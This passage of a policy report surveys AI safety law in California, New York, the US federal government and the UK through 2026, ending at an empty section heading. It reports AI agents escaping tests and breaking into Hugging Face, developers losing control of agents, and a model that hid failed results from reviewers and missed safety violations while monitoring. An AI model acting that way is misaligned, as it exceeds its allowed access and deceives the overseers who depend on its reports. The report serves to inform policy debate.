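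SB 53 also allows a company to remove a promise from its framework before releasing a model, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A court could enforce the version in force at the time, but it couldn't restore the old one or rule that the reasons were poor. Less than two months after SB 53 began to make such pledges enforceable, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. Still, the law gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, which are now riskier than vague ones.

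Courts can probably enforce the steps a company promises in its framework more easily than the judgements it makes under that framework. A judge can establish whether the company ran a promised test, or whether the committee named in the framework met before a release. Proving that a model had crossed a danger threshold is much harder when the company decides that for itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of "critical" cyber capability, for which the framework requires safeguards before development can continue (Fortune, July 2026). To prove a breach on that ground, the attorney general would need expert witnesses and the company's internal test results.

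### The first year

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case under SB 53's penalty clause so far. The suit against OpenAI relies on older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that other laws forbid. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas a judge can order a company to change its practices under the older laws.

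The allegations are close to what SB 53 was meant to address. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It also says the company recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. None of this has been tested at trial. If the figure of 80 is right, the state could learn about most of these incidents only by subpoena, if at all, even though SB 53 was designed to keep it informed of dangerous incidents.

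Outsiders can't yet judge how well companies have complied with the reporting duty, since Cal OES won't publish its first summary until January. The November Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and colleagues is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice. They describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to check. They want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider it an open question which companies such laws should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that the level of detail is more urgent, because nobody can verify compliance with a framework when its wording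 can be read in two ways.

Since the study was finished, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Its advice on how much to trust companies therefore calls for some care, although its recommendation of stronger checks hardly favours those companies.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

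The original act applied to models above 10^26 operations whose computing costs exceeded $100 million (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The final act adopts California's definition of a covered model and its $500 million revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still three times California's maximum (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

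New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in two ways that matter in practice. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions, and the legislature then has to act. New York's office could clarify some vague terms by regulation, which makes the law easier to tighten as standards improve but also easier for a future governor to loosen.

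A company that operates in both states can largely use one framework for both laws, which saves it money. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing frameworks, and lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois has since enacted its law. If several large states copy one another, weaknesses in California's law will spread too, unless Congress overrides all the state laws.

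### Does disclosure lead anywhere?

Critics think these laws mostly write existing company practices into law. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intent", whereas catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that companies write the standards by which they grade their own work.

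Supporters reply that nobody knew enough in 2025 to write anything better. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the act a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency". The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings adds that annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports give regulators regular information instead of a single check.

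SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time, so the criticism that it "freezes" industry practice isn't quite right. But the law sets almost no minimum standards, so practice can get worse as easily as better. The law also hasn't stopped California from going further. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Fortune (2026) noted that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

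In September Newsom signed two laws to prepare for outside checks. One sets up certification for "independent verification organisations" that can assess models, and the other regulates AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then gave officials two months to advise on placing such organisations inside the developers' labs, having them verify the frameworks, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of an incident. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Officials then recommended that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and that it be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

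Supporters were right that a disclosure law could quickly lead to something stricter. But the evidence that changed minds came mainly from hacked companies, OpenAI's own announcements and the attorney general's investigation. SB 53's reports have played little visible part. If the law had defined an incident more broadly in 2025, the state might have had the same evidence earlier and without a lawsuit.

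On 7 December 2026, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would place evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure. The attorney general is a co-sponsor. Newsom's final term ends in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bill.

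## What happened to US federal AI safety policy when the administration changed?

President Trump revoked the main federal order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and Congress has not replaced it with a statute. The revocation ended the order's reporting duties, but the government's model-testing centre kept working under new names. By mid-2026 the same administration was asking companies to let officials examine their unreleased models, though companies could refuse.

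### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but needs a power granted by Congress to impose a duty on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that helps the government get what it needs for national defence and allows the president to demand information from industry.

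The order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The order did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

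The Defense Production Act let Biden start collecting information without waiting for Congress. Critics objected that he was stretching a defence law to cover commercial software, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. Trump didn't need a vote or a public consultation to do so. He signed Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden's orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

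In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the rule when Biden left office. A final regulation would probably have lasted longer than the order, because an agency has to justify withdrawing one, as the Reagan administration learned when it tried to rescind a rule on airbags. The order's computing threshold survives in California's SB 53, a state law that uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and that a president can't revoke.

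Much of the guidance survived too. Three days after the revocation, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new policy, so agencies could keep the rest. A year later, workshop slides from NIST (2026) still listed its guidance on secure software development for "dual-use foundation models" as current work. NIST had written that guidance because of Biden's order, which used the term for very powerful models.

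The same slides list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST published it in January 2023, before Biden's order, because an act passed at the end of Trump's first term required it to. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The edit was political, but the administration wanted to keep the rest of the framework.

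### One testing centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 without an act of Congress, so a later commerce secretary could rename it, change its tasks or close it. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

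In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to SSTI, the department also adjusted the centre's priorities so that the centre could be industry's main point of contact in the government. Liu sees this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* was more positive. The group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the continued work on testing models and finding security flaws, and said Congress should make sure the centre had enough money and authority.

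CAISI renegotiated the Biden-era testing agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). More developers therefore let the federal government test their models under Trump than under Biden, although participation is voluntary.

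A presidential order of 29 September 2026 gave CAISI its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump wanted to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the change covers official documents and communications.

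The centre's tasks hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes some of them in nearly the same words as the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI". Staff make voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons. They also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last role could be awkward if Congress asked the centre to help write binding rules at home.

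The centre's leadership has had much less continuity. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, officials hired a new director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime, and he was still doing so in November.

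The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

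Technical work has nevertheless continued. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without it. The draft fills a gap in the international network's July guidance on testing, which left such studies out. CAISSI has also published practices for preparing for incidents during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can learn from these documents how CAISSI thinks evaluators should work, which may help to produce a standard one day, but they can learn much less about what its own tests have found.

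### Executive Order 14409

Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, came on 2 June 2026. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary review that would work as follows:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
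2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others can use it to attack.

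The 30-day period is a maximum and ends with the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Officials don't get a veto at the end. The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models.

This wording only stops officials from using that section to create a licensing system, though Liu reads it as a ban on mandatory licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer may well cooperate with a voluntary review if it thinks the alternative is an order like that.

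Biden's order let officials compel companies to hand over test results but gave them no right to use the model itself, while Trump's gives officials access to the model only if the company agrees. Biden's threshold was public and easy to calculate in advance. The NSA's is based on the danger that worries the government, which makes it better targeted but much harder for outsiders to check. Trump's order is confined almost entirely to cyber security, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon doesn't bring it under the order.

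On 4 August, three days after the deadline, the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the review. The White House had no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker, because a small company needs to understand it before deciding whether to take part.

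Supporters in industry called the order a sensible first attempt that wouldn't hold back innovation, while critics called it toothless. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and it gathers sensitive details about models in federal computer systems that would attract hackers. But early access could help officials find dangerous flaws before an attacker does.

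Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security that directs agencies to ensure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". So the administration does set safety conditions for AI when the government is the customer, which is where Liu thinks it has the most leverage.

### A "morally binding" commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and to give its oversight staff enough power to prevent models from hacking into other systems. Outside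 assessors evaluate the company, and an independent committee of its board reviews internal reports on how well the controls work.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though it had no announced means of enforcement. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If someone misused a model, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to handle it. Duball points out that he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for deceiving consumers. "Morally binding" therefore seems to mean that the signatories ought to keep their word and that the federal government has no particular plan if they don't. OpenAI's experience in California suggests that state prosecutors might have one.

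Mark Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start", much as the Biden administration had described the 2023 promises. The new text goes further on outside audits and the board's role, and the companies have since agreed to dates for both. But by November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether they were keeping their promises.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Pascal has the stronger case on the race, since several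 of these companies have already weakened promises to pause because of their competitors. A joint promise by all six companies helps a little, but any of them can still break it first.

### Attempts at a statute

Much of the debate about AI in Congress has been over pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt by Republicans that November. In December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, because a president can't cancel a state's law by executive order.

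The most developed proposal came from three Republicans and three Democrats in the House, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy models.

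In return, large developers would have federal duties much like those in SB 53, including publishing a safety framework. The revenue threshold would be the same, and the definition of a catastrophe much the same. But fines could reach $1 million a day, rather than $1 million per violation as in California, and the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law.

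Obernolte wanted a clear national framework that would promote innovation and protect people from new risks. Trahan's office argued that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers belong at the federal level. It said the draft would "federalise" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the new standards. Roll Call noted that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalising a state law and pre-empting it.

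Carson called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it overrides. Unions and consumer advocates also objected. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of their colleagues had helped to write it.

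As written, the federal duties are somewhat stronger than California's, so losing the states' existing frontier laws wouldn't be a great loss. The harm would come from preventing states from adding new rules. California's officials recommended baseline standards and an emergency shutdown power after the incidents of 2026, and a three-year pause would probably have prevented the state from acting on that advice. Three years is a fair compromise only if Congress or a federal agency keeps improving the rules in the meantime, and Congress doesn't have a good record of doing so.

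Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relays October 2026 reporting by Politico, the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as this didn't affect their independence. Anthropic said the bill contains "sensible policies" that it has supported since June.

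The power to block a release would be a big change, because no federal official clearly has it now. The thresholds are high, but they refer to a risk of harm, so the government wouldn't have to wait for 50 deaths before acting. It would have to show that the risk existed, though, and nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. The Commerce Department would also need people who could judge the evaluators' work, and its AI centre is small and has no permanent head. Because a regulated company drafted the bill, legislators should check whether the thresholds suit the public as well as they suit the company.

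Congress could also put the testing centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Obernolte that would do this and authorise the centre's funding. This is probably the least controversial of the proposals. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

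By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None has become a general law on frontier safety. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that technical progress had made an earlier House task force's ideas obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump opposes federal legislation.

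Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses and must be reintroduced, and Republicans such as Obernolte will lose their committee chairs. Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bipartisan bill is therefore still the most likely to succeed, which may keep some form of pre-emption in the negotiations.

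### Why some of the work survived

The legal basis of each instrument explains part of what happened to it.

| Instrument | What it rests on | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Executive Order 14110 | A presidential order using the Defense Production Act | Another order, which Trump signed in January 2025 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | An act of Congress that requires a voluntary framework | An act to end NIST's task, though officials can edit the text |
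| The testing centre, now CAISSI | A Commerce Department decision | Another decision by the department |
| Testing agreements with developers | The consent of both sides | Either side losing interest |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | A presidential order and the companies' consent | Another order, or companies declining to take part |
| Joint Commitment | The signatories' promises | A company breaking its promise |

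The testing centre and its agreements survived with almost no legal protection, probably in part because both sides found them useful. Companies got expert testing and a friendly contact in government, and officials got an early look at models that could be used to attack American computer networks. Changing "safety" to "standards" and then to "super intelligence" also let a new administration adopt work that it might otherwise have associated with Biden.

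Events also helped the centre survive. Trump's officials moved towards reviewing models in a year when AI became much better at hacking and agents escaped from their tests. Without them, the centre might not have lasted, so its survival is weak evidence that voluntary institutions can generally outlast a change of government. It is also a single case, and the same president could still reverse course.

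The mandatory reporting requirement disappeared most completely, and it was the part that companies would have been least likely to continue on their own. A statute would have prevented a president from revoking the requirement by order, but it would not have protected the staff, budget or public reports of the agency receiving the information.

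## How has UK AI safety policy fared under three prime ministers?

Since 2023, three prime ministers from two parties have supported the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, but none has introduced a bill to regulate the companies that develop those models. Labour promised such a law in 2024. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the second Labour prime minister since then, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislates further.

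### Sunak's principles and his institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided in March 2023 to manage AI without a new law. It gave existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, broad principles to apply in their own fields. Lord Harper, a minister in that government, still defended this approach in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He thinks regulators should balance the principles against their duties on growth and innovation, and he opposes a single AI regulator.

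This works reasonably well for a diagnostic tool, because a regulator already checks medical products. A frontier model can serve many purposes, and it may do harm before it is deployed, as OpenAI's agent did during a test. No existing regulator is clearly responsible for that.

Sunak dealt with frontier models separately. In 2023 he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street, and they told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Safety Institute back to that meeting. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November. It was a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so he could set it up quickly without an act of Parliament, but this also meant it had no legal powers. Developers agreed to let it test their models,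 and ministers put off binding duties until they understood the risks better.

### Starmer's unfulfilled promise

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Although a King's Speech sets out the laws a government plans to pass, this one named no AI bill.

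The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The campaign group ControlAI points out that the government also promised to turn AISI into a statutory body. These steps would have given the companies a legal duty and the institute a legal status that a later minister couldn't end with an announcement.

Ministers then put the bill off. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they planned a larger bill, which would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work and take at least another year. Adding copyright tied a law for a handful of developers to a much wider dispute between technology companies and the creative industries.

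The government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Critics worried that it would now concentrate on crime and hostile states. But Kyle wrote in a letter about the renamed institute that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI has continued to study loss of control.

Parliament did pass one relevant law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Rough reports that ministers had not used these powers by October. Regulations would be quicker to make than a new act, but a power aimed mainly at illegal content looks like a doubtful basis for telling a company how to contain a model during training.

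When Starmer left office in July 2026, the manifesto promise was two years old and Parliament had never seen a frontier AI bill.

### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham became prime minister in the week of 20 July, as Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) recorded in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that same week.

The new government abolished DSIT, the department that had promised the bill and employed the people working on it. Science and innovation now appear in the title of a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and "digital" in the title of the culture department. AI is nonetheless better represented at the top of government, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet, unlike earlier AI ministers. He works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

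Members of Parliament soon asked what the new government planned to do. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic but planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

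Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also wrote to Narayan. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which did not commit it to any of them. That month Burnham promised at the UN to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems.

The government announced more specific measures on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers also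 promised to support AI verification, which checks whether developers' claims about their systems are true. Details would follow in the coming months.

Ministers committed firmly to the practical measures but not to the legal ones. They would "explore" strengthening cyber security law and "look at" how organisations could report near misses. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not name a case where legislation was necessary.

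He compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills but the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four factory inspectors. This is a good argument for an expert body like AISI, which employs over a hundred technical specialists. But unlike the inspectors, AISI has no act to enforce.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

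Starmer's government introduced this bill in November 2025, and Burnham's has kept it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its main provisions. The bill would tighten cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines.

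The duties therefore fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked. A developer could be covered because it runs a data centre, but these provisions wouldn't require it to test its models, give AISI access to them or delay their release.

In October ministers said they would consider using the bill and the wider rules around it to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that evade human oversight. On 27 November attackers using AI tools hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. Officials took its online services down as a precaution. Payments continued, and three days later Burnham said there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

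The government then announced an amendment to the bill that would commit ministers to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. This is a sensible response to the attack, but it would give nobody a new power over AI developers, and ministers could still decide after the review to leave government services out. At the end of November the government had not yet tabled the amendment.

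The bill would let ministers add requirements later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham accepted that the bill doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much more. It opened its inquiry on 13 October (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told members about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded the same day, followed by AISI and senior officials. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published its report on 18 November.

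The first column below lists the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found. The second gives a rough judgement of what came closest to filling each gap in Britain in early December.

| Gap | Nearest existing measure |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | No official threshold for frontier models |
| Legal powers to get access to models | AISI's voluntary arrangements with developers |
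| Independent verification of safety claims | AISI's tests, and promised support for verification |
| Controls on training, containment and internal use | AISI's plan to develop best practice |
| Safety evidence before release | Evidence that developers choose to share |
| Compulsory incident reporting | The Cyber Bill's 24-hour rule for serious attacks, once it is law |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Requests to the developer |
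| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing weights | Developers' own policies |
| Liability and redress | General consumer, equality and data protection law |
| Whistleblower protection | General employment law |

The committee thinks Britain may need to combine five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for people whose rights are breached, a criminal offence of misusing models for harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It also says the government should explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

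The duty to prevent harm resembles the general duty in Britain's workplace safety law. Such duties are hard to enforce before harm occurs, which is presumably one reason the committee also wants targeted rules.

Filling these gaps would require a regulator to receive incident reports, demand access to models and decide when to stop a release. AISI does none of this at present, and the committee emphasises that it is not a regulator. Ministers would have to give these powers to AISI, an existing regulator or a new body.

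The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, and it doesn't appear to have replied formally by early December. Its answer to another committee suggests caution. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined existing protections and their shortcomings and, according to Business Quarter, recommended comprehensive AI legislation with duties proportionate to risk. The government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators in its reply on 20 November, much as Sunak's ministers had in 2023.

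### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Nine days later AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The government published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the following day. The directors saw evidence that the practice was speeding up development, but said it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go. In the extreme case, AI could build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

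Burnham read the directors' conclusion to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees (transcript in Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The directors believe, again with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them".

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of their evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures are self-reported, and "led" could mean several things, but Anthropic's increase over six months is hard to explain by definitions alone.

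More worryingly, AISI's own tests found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought (the written reasoning). In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. A developer that relied on this model to supervise automated research would therefore miss many problems, and wouldn't know how far to trust its good behaviour in tests.

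*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI also measured the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

The letter adds urgency to the case for legislation, but a technical standard is no closer to being ready. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. Parliament can't require safeguards that don't exist yet, but it could impose duties that don't depend on them, such as those on access, incident reporting and stopping when told to.

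### Burnham's four principles

Burnham answered the letter with four principles, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) sets out in full. First, people must be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene. Second, developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Third, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, possibly from inside the developers' labs. Fourth, AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep their models away from bad actors.

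Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report. They match it on incident reporting and independent verification, and partly on containment. They don't mention liability or whistleblowers, and it is unclear from the word "intervene" whether a government could order a company to stop. Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept such principles, since Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed.

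### What survived and what didn't

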